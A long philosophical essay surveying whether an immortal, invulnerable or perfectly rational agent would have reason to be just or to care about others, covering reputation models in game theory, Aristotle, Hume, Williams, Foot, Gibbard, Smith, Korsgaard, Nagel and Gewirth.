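An agent that foresaw everything would foresee its own conduct, so it could not sincerely make a promise it was going to break. If nobody could read its intentions, it could still lie, and would then have all the advantages the ring gave Gyges. If everyone could read them, it would be as badly off as the driver in the desert, and Gauthier's case for constraint would apply to it in full. But in either case, an agent that could cross the desert without help would not need to be trusted.

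### Reputation over an endless life

Two immortals may never reach a last round, in which case backward induction cannot start. Death also cannot end their relationship, which removes one reason to give the future less weight than the present. But an immortal's dealings with any particular mortal do end. A mortal it cheats can retaliate for a few decades at most, and one on his deathbed cannot retaliate at all. If anything restrains a self-interested immortal from cheating mortals, it will usually be the effect on its dealings with mortals it has yet to meet.

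Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, analysed this situation. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but observes everything that happened before. The long-lived player has a strategy to which it would most like to commit itself publicly, which economists call its Stackelberg strategy. Its opponents think there is at least a tiny chance that it is the kind of player that always follows this strategy. Levine and Fudenberg proved that as the player becomes more patient, the least it can get in equilibrium approaches what a real commitment would have earned it. (In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.)

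Suppose a miller is immortal. Each morning he either sets his scales accurately or rigs them, while that day's farmer decides whether to bring him grain. By evening, everyone knows what he did. A farmer comes only if she thinks the scales are probably accurate. The miller's payoff is 3 if he trades honestly, 5 if he cheats a farmer who comes, and 1 if nobody comes. At first, people think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is too honest ever to rig the scales.

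Suppose the miller sets the scales honestly on a day when the farmer thought this no more than 50% likely. By Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change probabilities, the chance that the miller is incorruptible at least doubles. Starting from 0.001, this chance can double only nine times, to 0.512, because a tenth doubling would take it above 1. So if the miller is always honest, at most nine farmers will stay away. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, derives the general limit, ln *μ* / ln *q*, where *μ* is the initial chance that the player is committed and *q* is the confidence its opponents need. For the miller this is about 9.97, so the limit is again nine farmers.

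At worst, all nine of those days come at the start. If *w* is the weight he gives to each day compared with the day before, constant honesty brings him an average of at least *w*⁹ × 3 + (1 − *w*⁹) × 1. That is about 1.8 when *w* is 0.9, 2.8 when it is 0.99 and 2.98 when it is 0.999. A very patient miller can therefore count on nearly 3 a day. He may do even better by cheating occasionally, so he will not necessarily always be honest.

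Much depends on what the farmers can observe. If they could check the scales only by bringing grain, a district that distrusted the miller would stay away and learn nothing about him. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when different strategies can look the same to opponents. Memory also matters. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, described by Wolitzky, partners know only about recent conduct. Trust recovers gradually after each betrayal, and the long-lived player betrays its partners again once its recent record is clean.

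The economists Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, a self-interested player eventually loses its reputation for being committed if partners see only imperfect signs of how it has behaved. While its reputation is good enough, partners put a bad sign down to chance, so it can cheat now and then with little harm to itself, but over time the bad signs add up. The player may still have earned a high income overall, because the early rounds count for most of it. That does little to help the mortals who deal with an immortal after its reputation has gone. Wolitzky adds that reputation can persist if people think there is always some chance that the player's character has changed.

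The theorem also does not imply that the most profitable reputation is a morally good one. In Wolitzky's example, the shop loses 1 when it fights a rival, gets 0 when it accommodates one, and gets more than 1 when a rival stays away. It would most like to commit to fighting every time, since this deters rivals. An immortal tyrant who wanted tribute might likewise profit most from being known to punish every refusal. Immortality makes reputation more valuable, but an agent that needs only submission has less use for a reputation for honesty than one that needs willing partners.

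### Would immortals need justice?

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives two reasons to doubt that the gods would have any use for justice. In Book X, he argues that the happiest life is one of contemplation, and he supports this by considering what the gods, the happiest of all beings, could be doing. He thinks it would be absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits. They also have no dangers to face bravely, nobody to give money to and no bad appetites to control. Since they are alive and cannot be asleep, only contemplation is left. Book V gives a more exact reason, which is that justice holds between those who can have too much or too little of good things. Since the gods presumably cannot have too much, justice is "essentially something human".

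The arguments in these passages depend on the gods having no needs, and an immortal being could still have needs. The gods of Greek and Roman myth never died, but they fought over kingdoms. Hobbes mentions that Jupiter deposed his father, Saturn. An immortal that wants what mortals have would have many occasions for injustice. Aristotle also considers only what the gods might need, but a mortal who left a deposit with a god might badly need it back.

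The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed Aristotle's point in *The Therapy of Desire*. Fischer's *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (1999) quotes her view that courage is a way of acting in the face of death and that moderation controls appetites that could cause illness and eventually death. Justice, she argues, distributes things people need to live, such as food. If people did not need these things, their distribution would matter less or not at all. Bierson's *And All Shall Be Changed* quotes her conclusion that justice would then become "optional or pointless".

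Fischer replies that immortals could still suffer terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from people they love. Their suffering could also last indefinitely. Some might be unable to die of hunger yet lack a decent standard of living, so fair distribution would still matter to them. He does not regard the question as settled, but his examples show that Nussbaum's argument applies better to invulnerable beings than to merely immortal ones. Her earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness* tied courage to "the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*), so an immortal that could suffer serious damage could be brave in that sense.

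Bierson points out that Nussbaum's argument concerns the distribution of goods in a community, whereas keeping promises belongs to the part of justice that covers dealings between individuals. He thinks promises would also matter less if nobody died, and cites Philippa Foot's example of parents who rely on someone's promise to secure their children's future if they die. If the parents were mortal and the guardian immortal, the guardian would in one way be ideal, because it would certainly outlive them. But after their deaths the parents could not complain if it broke its word, and if there were no witnesses, the children might never learn what it had promised.

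Bierson argues that justice could have value even for an agent with no needs, because virtues affect what we enjoy as well as what we do. He says a god could have courage without ever using it, just as someone who has never been in danger can be brave if she would act well in danger. He admits that the god might not care whether it had this trait, since he himself would not be moved by the criticism that he could not hunt with a spear. But virtues also shape enjoyment. A generous friend is delighted by news of a promotion that might make an envious friend bitter. In the Christian paradise he has in mind, nobody would need rescuing, but people would still need justice to enjoy their proper relations with one another.

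This would give an invulnerable immortal a reason to care about others, as long as others existed whose good it could enjoy. The reason is prudential, but it favours real moral concern, because an envious agent could not get the same enjoyment by pretending to care. An agent that preferred conquest might deny that it was missing anything. To disagree, Bierson would have to hold that some things are worth enjoying regardless of what an agent wants.

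### The afterlife as a reconciliation

Other philosophers have appealed to immortality to reconcile duty with happiness. Hobbes dismisses the Foole's suggestion that someone might gain heaven by injustice, since the only imaginable way to gain it is by keeping covenants. He also argues that we have no natural knowledge of what happens after death, and uses this against people who think they can earn salvation by killing or deposing a sovereign. The same ignorance is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove by reason alone that honesty will earn an eternal reward.

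Kant did not claim to have such a proof in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He held that we have a duty to promote the highest good, in which people are perfectly virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be, so we must believe it is possible. No finite being is perfectly virtuous at any moment of its life, so he thought we have to assume an endless life in which we can keep coming closer. He thought we also have to assume a God who matches happiness to virtue, because nature does not.

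Kant insisted that the hope of happiness is not what makes duty binding. He even thought it fortunate that we have no proof of God and eternity, because if we were as certain of them as we are of what we see, we would obey the moral law mostly out of fear and never from duty. If there were such an afterlife, an agent with complete foreknowledge would have this certainty. It would always have a prudential reason to do right, and Kant's argument suggests that it would never do right from duty.

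Sidgwick had more need of an afterlife, because he thought it reasonable to pursue both one's own greatest happiness and the happiness of all. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that these aims would never conflict if a just God rewarded people for doing their duty. Without such a guarantee, practical reason would contradict itself whenever they did. Sidgwick did not think that ethics alone could establish the guarantee, and he rejected Kant's solution because he could not see how to believe something for practical purposes without other grounds for thinking it true. He later helped found the Society for Psychical Research, which looked for evidence of life after death, among other things.

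The reconciliation requires someone who knows of every wrong and makes up for every sacrifice, so evidence of survival after death would not have been enough. An immortal agent that answered to nobody would have endless time to enjoy whatever it had taken. If it also had full foreknowledge, it would know that no judgement was coming.

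## Can an agent reason without error and care about no one else?

An agent that nobody can punish, and that needs nothing from anyone, may have no prudential reason to treat others well. It could still have other reasons to do so, because an agent can want things besides its own good. A mother, for example, may want her children to flourish long after she is dead. On a desire-based, or Humean, theory, an agent's reasons depend on what it wants, so she has as much reason to provide for them as to look after herself. But the same theory seems to imply that an agent that wants nothing for others has no reason to help them, however well it reasons.

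### Hume on what reason can do

The classic argument for this view comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world. Desires do not represent anything, so a craving for figs cannot be false. Hume concluded that desires and actions can neither agree with reason nor conflict with it.

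Hume thought reason could guide conduct in two ways. We can use it to discover that something we would want exists, and to work out how to get it. A thirsty traveller learns that there is a well beyond the hill and that the left-hand path leads there. If either belief is false, we may loosely call her walk unreasonable, but the mistake is in the belief. Hume added that we pity people for such errors rather than blame them, so the errors cannot be what makes actions immoral. An agent that knew all the facts would never make such errors, so on his account nobody could call it unreasonable, even loosely.

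Hume illustrated the point by claiming that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He said the same about choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, and about preferring a lesser good to a greater one. So his argument does not favour selfishness, because if it works, reason requires neither prudence nor moral concern.

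The argument assumes that reason can assess only what is true or false. Intentions are neither, yet someone who intends to cycle to the shops but does not intend to get on her bike has reasoned badly. Later Humeans usually accept that reason requires an agent's aims to be coherent. This gives reason a larger role than Hume allowed, perhaps large enough to lead a selfish agent to care about others.

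### Williams's argument

The British philosopher Bernard Williams developed a more generous version of Hume's view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He distinguished two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve one of the person's motives, while on the external reading it can be true whatever those motives are. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. They know he hates everything about military life but still insist, so they must mean their claim externally.

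Williams called everything that motivates an agent its "subjective motivational set". Besides desires, the set can include loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and habits of evaluation, none of which need be selfish. As well as finding means to ends, deliberation can fit several aims into a schedule, settle which of two matters more, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening. Vividly imagining an outcome can create a desire for it or destroy one. But deliberation must not rest on false beliefs. Williams introduced the example of the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin, and held that the man only thinks he has a reason to drink it. In Williams's later wording, an agent has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from its motivational set to doing it.

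Williams's case against external reasons starts from the idea that if something is a reason, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason, and it must then help explain what they do. An external reason to enlist could not by itself explain Owen's enlisting, because he would have had that reason even while he had no inclination to go. If he came to believe that family honour is a reason to enlist, that belief might explain it. But a man who believes this is already disposed to act on it, so he now has an internal reason as well.

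Williams therefore asks how Owen could come to believe that he has a reason to join the army. His family might persuade him with moving speeches, but that would not show that he had the reason all along. Defenders of external reasons have to say that if Owen deliberated correctly, he would acquire the belief, and the motive with it, whatever he wanted at the start. Williams replies that deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen could reason soundly from his present motives to joining the army, he had an internal reason from the beginning. Otherwise, he has no motive from which to reach that conclusion. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, and that using them to suggest someone is irrational is "bluff".

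The argument applies equally to unpleasant people and to sympathetic ones like Owen. In a later essay, *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly and, when told he has a reason to be nicer to her, says he really does not care. We can call him cruel or selfish and say that things would be better if he changed. But if sound reasoning from his motives could not lead him to treat her better, then on Williams's view he has no reason to change.

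We would rarely know that someone was in this position. The husband might feel ashamed if he pictured an ordinary evening as his wife experiences it. Williams saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion, so even if we understand a person well, it may be unclear what he has reason to do. But Williams found no guarantee that everyone has a suitable motive to start from.

In their lecture notes *Self-interest*, Moore and Gottlieb raise a worry about blame. When we blame people, we expect them to be able to reason their way to admitting that they acted wrongly. If the husband cannot do this, morality may seem not to apply to him. That follows only if moral rules cannot apply to people who have no reason to obey them, which Philippa Foot denied.

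### Foot on morality and etiquette

Foot's 1972 article, *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, takes its title from Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given what they want, and categorical imperatives, which apply regardless of what they want. If we tell a traveller to take a certain train home and then learn that he is not going home, we withdraw the advice, but we do not withdraw "you shouldn't steal" when a thief tells us he has no interest in honesty.

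Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette, like moral rules, apply even to people who don't care about them. For example, etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation. Someone who thinks this is silly and replies in the first person has still broken the rule, but few of us would conclude that he had a reason to follow it. So the fact that moral rules apply to everyone does not show that everyone has a reason to obey them. Anyone who thinks morality has an authority that etiquette lacks needs a further argument, and Foot thought nobody had supplied one.

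Philippa Foot thought that decent people have reasons to act morally because they care about justice and about other people's suffering. She compared them to volunteers in a war against oppression, who may fight as steadfastly as conscripts. In her view, a person who does not care about these things has no such reason.

Foot later gave up the assumption that reasons depend on an agent's interests and desires. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that we evaluate human beings, like other living things, by what their way of life requires. An oak needs deep roots, and a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another, so a person who gives no weight to promises or to others' needs has a defective will. Foot came to regard this as a defect in practical rationality too, so the cruel husband would be irrational even if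 his aims were consistent.

This standard comes from how human beings live. A tiger that hunts alone is not defective, and a self-sufficient being of some other kind might not be defective if it ignored everyone else. Foot's later view may therefore imply that the husband is defective without implying anything about a god.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard described a worse character than the cruel husband, who is merely indifferent. Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, seeks other people's suffering for its own sake. He knows all the relevant facts, and his aims fit together perfectly.

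Gibbard used Caligula to question whether consistency alone could lead an agent to morality. On Gibbard's own theory, to call something a reason is to express acceptance of a norm, so people who reject cruelty can still say that Caligula has reason to stop. The American philosopher Sharon Street instead holds, as quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, that a fact is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the agent's other judgements about reasons. If a man thinks he has reason to mock his brother but much stronger reasons to keep the peace at home, his first judgement may not withstand this scrutiny. But Caligula's judgement that he has reason to torture conflicts with nothing else he values.

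According to Guardo, Street accepts that such a Caligula is possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. On her view, then, reason would require him to do wrong. She thinks humans have similar reasons only because they happen to share a nature and similar circumstances. A real emperor would probably also want some affection, which might conflict with his cruelty, but an immortal of another species need not start with any of our values.

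Street accepts this result partly because she thinks it is worse to hold that some truths about reasons do not depend on what anyone values. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value. If selection had nothing to do with these independent truths, our judgements would match them only by luck, and most would probably be wrong. The claim that selection made us good at detecting these truths is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one explains the evidence better. People who felt they had reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not this feeling corresponded to any independent truth.

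Guardo notices a weakness in the first half of this argument, which is that the claim that we know almost nothing about our reasons could be unwelcome and still be true. People who find Caligula's supposed reasons incredible might also prefer to look again for a flaw in the argument from evolution. Parfit treats such verdicts as grounds for rejecting desire-based theories altogether.

### Would perfect reasoners want the same things?

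Williams held that reasons depend on motives, but his view allows that every agent would reach the same motives by reasoning well enough. Michael Smith, the philosopher who imagined meeting the stranger with the parcels, defended this possibility in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He revisited the argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024).

On his account, we can criticise someone's desires if they rest on ignorance or a failure of imagination, or if they are not suitably general and unified. He recognised that people might pass all these tests and still want different things, but he thought that what is desirable could not depend on these accidental differences. He therefore added that something is desirable in itself only if everyone whose desires survived all reasoned criticism would converge on wanting it.

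On Smith's account, an outcome is desirable only if all perfectly reasoning agents would converge on wanting it. Suppose a perfectly reasoning Caligula would never come to want suffering to end. The end of suffering would then not be desirable in Smith's sense, and even kind people would lack this sort of reason to bring it about. Caligula's cruel desires would give him no such reason either, since kind people would not come to share them. Smith therefore needed to show that a perfectly reasoning Caligula would change his mind.

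It is hard to see what would change Caligula's desire to make others suffer. Smith interprets the demand for vivid imagination as a demand for a kind of coherence: someone who is pleased when he imagines an outcome should be disposed to bring it about. Caligula is delighted when he imagines his victims' agony, so by this standard he should be disposed to cause it. "Everyone should suffer" is as general as "no one should suffer", and an agent with one overriding aim could hardly be more unified. If we also require a perfect reasoner to have sympathy, Caligula fails, but then we have assumed the concern for others that the argument was supposed to establish. Smith now thinks that the route he took in the book "leads to a dead end".

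### Must an ideal agent want to help?

Smith has since turned to constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, says the theory promises "the holy grail of moral philosophy", an argument that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

The latest version is in Smith's *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), which defines an agent as something that can learn what the world is like and realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has these capacities to the greatest possible degree and has them robustly, meaning it would still have them if things had gone slightly differently. Suppose a man of forty thinks clearly only because at twenty he happened not to feel like ruining his mind with drink. His capacities are not robust, because a different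 whim would have destroyed them. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must want, as ends in themselves, to have these capacities in future and not to interfere with its later use of them.

Smith then extends the argument to other people. An agent that succeeds only because others happen not to want to deceive or obstruct it is fragile in the same way. So ideal agents need other ideal agents around them, who all want every agent to have these capacities and don't want to interfere with anyone's use of them. In Smith's theory, what we have reason to do depends on what our ideal counterparts would want us to do. Everyone, even Caligula, would therefore have a reason to help others, including infants and many animals, and a reason not to interfere with them. Everyone also has a reason to do whatever they want, and Smith accepts that the weights of the three reasons vary and are often vague.

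The philosopher Michael Bukoski objects that Smith assumes too much. According to Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Bukoski first questions why an ideal agent should have to preserve its capacities, given that a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until its job is done, and that the job of realising one's desires is never done. For example, someone who wants to be a good friend never finishes being one.

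Bukoski also objects that Smith treats an agent's relation to other people as just like its relation to its own future self, which looks like an assumption of impartiality. Lindeman thinks Smith needs only two similarities between these relations. An agent can affect other people's capacities, as it can affect those of its future self, and it may come to depend on other people, as its future self depends on it now. If it injures someone whose help it later needs, it damages its own future capacities. In principle, it could come to need anyone. So to be certain of remaining ideal, as far as this is up to it, it must want to help everyone and hinder no one.

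This reply avoids assuming impartiality, but it makes the argument rest entirely on dependence. An agent that might need any other agent's help might also have to fear any of them. Smith's ideal agents may interfere with those who are interfering with others, but an agent bent on securing its own capacities could seem to have reason to disable possible enemies before they do anything. The argument also infers what an agent must want from what it needs others to want. A tyrant whose guards were incapable of disloyalty would be safe from them without caring about them. Smith could answer that the guards must be ideal agents too, which would require the tyrant not to threaten their capacities. But his safety requires only their loyalty, and insisting that their agency be as secure as his assumes much of the concern that the argument was meant to prove.

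An agent could also secure its capacities without help, and Smith allows that agents may have within themselves what they need to overcome their vulnerabilities. If an agent's strength is a matter of luck, Smith can say that this strength would be fragile without the goodwill of others. But if nobody could help or hinder an agent in any possible circumstances, Lindeman's version of the argument would give that agent no reason to want anything for others, so the reason to help would disappear where the difference in power was greatest.

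In *Is Moral Motivation Rationally Required?*, Goldman (2010) answers no. He questions whether reason requires even prudence, and whether a requirement to care about others would follow if it did. Williams had taken a similar view of prudence. He held that a man who needs medicine has no internal reason to take it if, after clear thought and with no false beliefs, he has no interest in his health, though we would seldom be sure that anyone was like this. Goldman's second doubt applies to Smith's move from future selves to other people. Even if it were irrational to neglect one's own future, anyone who makes this move has to explain why it does not matter that other people's futures are not one's own.

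Goldman also discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. Goldman takes the case to show that rational agents need not be moved by their explicit judgements of right and wrong. But Huck ignores his judgement because he cares about Jim, so the case does not show that a rational agent could care about no one. Goldman supports that claim with separate arguments that moral incoherence is not irrationality in the ordinary sense and that reason does not require any moral concern.

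### What power takes away

Desire-based theories imply that gaining power does not in itself give an agent a reason to care about others or take such a reason away. Two captains might each have a ship, twenty sailors and a limited supply of water. One wants her sailors to live, while the other wants only to reach port with his cargo. Neither can sail without a crew, so both have reason to share the water, and an observer might not be able to tell which captain wants the sailors to live.

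Suppose both captains become able to sail alone. The first still has the same reason to share his water, but the second no longer has any, and if he wants more water for himself, he has a reason to stop sharing. Neither has changed what he ultimately wants. The second captain has lost a reason to keep his sailors fit for work, but he never had a reason to value their lives for their own sake.

Power may also corrupt people, but on this view it does so by changing their motives, not by helping them reason their way to a discovery. Power also gives a caring agent more reasons to help. If the first captain can now fetch water from a distant island, she has a reason to fetch it for her crew.

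Williams thought that even if reason does not require a sense of fairness, a society has good reason to bring its members up to have one. Parents and teachers can usually do this because children depend on them while their characters are forming. A community might not have that chance with an agent that was stronger than all its members and whose character was already formed. Its members could still argue with the agent, but if Williams is right, an argument would give it a reason to spare them only if the argument appealed to something the agent already cared about.

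## Does valuing yourself commit you to valuing others?

Philosophers in Kant's tradition have tried to derive moral concern from something every agent must do. Anyone who acts for a reason, even the coherent Caligula, treats some of their own aims as worth pursuing. These philosophers argue that this commits an agent to treating other people as important. If they are right, a selfish agent would find a mistake in its own choices if it thought about them clearly enough.

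The best-known version of the argument that valuing yourself commits you to valuing others is by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*. She argues that every agent has to value its own humanity, and that nobody can do so while treating everyone else's humanity as irrelevant.

### Why an agent has to value its own humanity

The argument for valuing oneself runs roughly as follows.

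1. Human beings are reflective. They can notice an impulse, step back from it and ask whether to act on it.
2. Someone who has stepped back cannot go ahead without a reason, and an impulse becomes a reason only if she endorses it.
3. To endorse some impulses and reject others, she needs a principle, and she sees that principle as an expression of who she is. Korsgaard calls this her practical identity, meaning a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
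4. She can give up most particular identities, such as being a nurse or a Catholic, but without any identity she would have no reasons and could not act.
5. She needs an identity because she is a reflective animal, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. Her particular identities therefore give her reasons only if it matters that she, as such an animal, lives up to them.
6. So if she acts for reasons at all, she must value her own humanity for its own sake.

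Suppose a nurse on a night shift wants to sleep. In Korsgaard's view, an animal's desires are its will, so a tired cat would lie down. The nurse can ask whether her tiredness is a reason to sleep now. As a nurse, she has to say no, and when reflection rejects an impulse, the result is an obligation. If she then asks why it matters that she acts as a nurse should, she may answer that the work gives her life a point. Teaching might have done the same, but she needs some identity or other. The importance of nursing therefore depends on whether it matters that she has the kind of life reflective animals need. If she thought that this did not matter at all, she would have no reason to stay awake or do anything else.

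This conclusion depends on denying that things can matter independently of what anyone values, a point on which Korsgaard and Parfit disagree. A nurse who thinks her patients' pain is bad in itself can give that as her reason for relieving it, without appealing to her own humanity.

Allan Gibbard, who invented the coherent Caligula, doubts that valuing something commits a person to valuing whatever makes it possible. An ascetic values resisting his bodily cravings, which he could not do without having them, but he need not value having them. Brown (2013), in *Reasons and Reflective Endorsement in Christine Korsgaard's The Sources of Normativity*, thinks that he must, in so far as he values the resistance. That seems right only for an ascetic who enjoys the struggle. One who would gladly take a pill to end his cravings does not value them. Korsgaard would have to answer that humanity is the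 source of reasons as well as a condition of them. Someone who obeys a royal decree need not value the paper it is written on, but she can hardly fail to value the king's authority, which is the source of her reason to obey.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who commented on the lectures in their book version (1996), questioned whether reflection requires principles at all. A father who sees his child drowning may endorse the impulse to save her without making a law for other occasions. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asked why the reflecting self must decide on the basis of reasons, which imply something general. Korsgaard replied that if a person's endorsements had no bearing on any other occasion, nothing would distinguish her from the impulses passing through her, and nobody would be choosing between them. Her reply makes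 it plausible that reflection requires some generality, but a general principle can still be brutal.

### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen imagined an idealised Mafioso who does not believe in relieving suffering because it is suffering, or in keeping promises because they are promises. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to walk away, he steels himself, because he could not live with himself if he failed. Like the nurse, he has stepped back from an impulse and acted on his practical identity. So if practical identity is the source of obligation, he seems obligated to do the hideous thing.

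Korsgaard accepted that in a sense he does, because he endorses the code. But she thought he also had a deeper obligation to give up his role, which he would discover if he reflected further. If he asked why strength and honour matter, he would find that they matter only because his humanity does. If her argument about other people also works, he would then have to value his victims' humanity too, and he could not do that and remain a Mafioso. Her reply therefore depends on that argument, because a Mafioso who had to value only his own humanity could keep his role.

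The reply also assumes that he ought to keep reflecting until no question remains. Under his code, that sort of brooding may well be contemptible. If the rule to keep reflecting binds him only because he endorses it, he can refuse it. If it binds him anyway, then not every norm gets its authority from an agent's endorsement. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea makes the related charge that Korsgaard cannot justify the critical resources that agents use to navigate their practical identities.

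Even if the Mafioso reflects as far as Korsgaard wants, he may not learn whether to carry out tonight's order to kill. She says in a note to the lectures that her argument does not imply that moral laws always override the laws of less fundamental identities, and she gives no account of how to settle conflicts between them. So the argument, if it works, gives him a reason not to kill, but he might still have sufficient reason to carry out the order.

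Other critics doubt that wrongdoing threatens a person's identity. In a passage that Downing quotes, Cohen says he could give nothing to help people dying far away and still be himself. He might even reflect, he says, that such selfishness was typical of him. Nagel objected that identity gives the wrong explanation even of good conduct. If a man accepts death rather than betray others to their killers, his reason is what would happen to them, and that is why he could not live with himself as a traitor. A man who protected them only to preserve his self-image would not be showing moral concern. Korsgaard could reply that a person's self-image explains why the danger to others matters to him, even though that image is not what he thinks about.

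### Can a reason belong to one person alone?

Korsgaard thinks it takes more than consistency to get from valuing your own humanity to valuing other people's. If my humanity makes my desires into reasons for me, consistency requires me to admit that yours makes your desires into reasons for you. We could both accept this and remain enemies. Korsgaard describes an egoist as someone who treats reasons as a kind of private property, and she tries to show that reasons cannot be private.

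Korsgaard models her argument on one about language by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose I have a sensation that I cannot describe to anyone, and I say "S" whenever I feel it. If "S" stands for whatever makes me feel like saying "S", I can never use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. As she reads Wittgenstein, meaning requires someone who lays down a rule and someone who might break it. She thinks reasons require both too. If a fact is a reason for me to act, I should act on it, and it must be possible for me to fail to do so.

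However, one person can be both parties, since Korsgaard distinguishes the thinking self from the acting self. The argument therefore shows at most that it must be possible to share my reasons, just as I must be able to teach others any language I invent. To show that other people do give us reasons, Korsgaard points to how we respond to speech. It is almost impossible to hear words in a language you know as mere noise. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you will probably picture one before you can decide not to. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. Korsgaard concludes that I have given you a reason to stop, though your own reasons may outweigh it.

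An egoist can answer that people are merely susceptible to pressure from one another. Korsgaard responds with an example. You are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it as well as dislike it, and that you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. You would demand this simply as a person, so you have to accept the same demand from the stranger.

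Brown reports an objection from Ken O'Day, who thinks that Korsgaard uses "sharing a reason" in two senses. I may share your reason by understanding it, or because it also counts as a reason for me. A chess player can understand and explain her opponent's reason to castle without having any reason to let him do it. A common language guarantees only that we can understand each other's reasons. Ayars (2024), in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, reports that philosophers have widely rejected Korsgaard's argument from language. Ayars adds that an egoist who says your reasons don't count for him does not seem confused about what reasons are.

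Korsgaard thinks egoism misdescribes ordinary conversation. Suppose a student comes to your office and asks to talk. You explain that you have a letter to finish, and the two of you agree to meet at three o'clock the next day. In her view, you and the student have reasoned together and made a single decision. If reasons were private, as the egoist holds, each of you would have consulted your own reasons separately, announced the result, and stopped once the two results happened to match. Her description suits a teacher and a student, who are already disposed to accommodate each other. But two people haggling over a carpet also exchange reasons until they agree on a price, and the egoist's description fits them well enough.

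Ayars defends a weaker claim, that any reason for one person to do something is also a reason for everyone else not to interfere. The defence depends on the theory that judging what someone should do is a kind of decision on that person's behalf. If you ask me to choose your dinner and I conclude that you should have the last burrito, I cannot coherently conclude that I should have it too. Similarly, if I judge that Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro, I cannot coherently judge that I should stop her. The chess player is a problem for this theory, since she seems coherent when she thinks that her opponent should castle and that she should prevent it.

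### One person among others

The question about changing places comes from Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). By altruism he meant everyday consideration for others, such as telling people that they have a flat tyre or a wasp on their hamburger, examples Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Nagel wanted to show that the principles behind such acts are as hard to escape as the laws of logic.

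Nagel distinguished subjective reasons, which are reasons only for a particular agent, from objective reasons, which are reasons for anyone. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the difference with two principles about happiness. If everyone has reason to promote her own happiness, I have no reason to promote yours, but I do if everyone has reason to promote anyone's happiness.

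Suppose someone is standing on your broken toe. You have a reason to pull your foot away. You can also describe the scene impersonally, as somebody standing on somebody's toe, and then add that the toe is yours. If you saw a reason to act only after adding this, Nagel argued, you would not be treating yourself as one person among others who are equally real. He called this practical solipsism. To avoid it, you have to accept that your pain gives anyone a reason to stop it, and so a stranger's pain gives you a reason too.

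The disputed step is from recognising that other people are real to accepting that their reasons are reasons for everyone. An egoist can take an impersonal view and still see that a person with a painful toe has a reason to pull her foot away. He would say the same if the toe were his. He treats everyone alike, himself included, but denies that the impersonal view must also reveal a reason for bystanders to act.

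Nagel later gave up the general conclusion. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he allowed that someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do so that gives nobody else a reason to help. Korsgaard thinks he concedes too much. A climber can usually explain what is good about climbing, such as the views or the challenge of overcoming fear. Korsgaard argues that even if we do not see the value of someone's ambition, respect for that person should lead us to treat it as a source of reasons.

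Nagel continued to believe that pain gives everyone reasons, because "suffering is a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer". That may be true, but it is a claim about what pain is like. An egoist could deny it and still believe that other people are as real as he is.

### Gewirth's claim to freedom and well-being

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must claim certain rights for itself and, to be consistent, grant them to all other agents. His argument would apply, for example, to a woman building a boat. She thinks the boat is worth the effort, or she would not bother. She cannot build it, or pursue any other purpose, without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so she must regard both as necessary. He inferred that she must claim a right to them, meaning that other people ought at least not to take them away. She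 bases this claim on being an agent with purposes, which is equally true of every other agent, so she contradicts herself if she denies them the same right.

The last inference is hard to dispute, and in later work Korsgaard uses a similar one in place of the argument from language. She compares humanity to citizenship. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, I cannot deny that other citizens may vote too. But this argument works only against someone who has already claimed a standing that others must respect.

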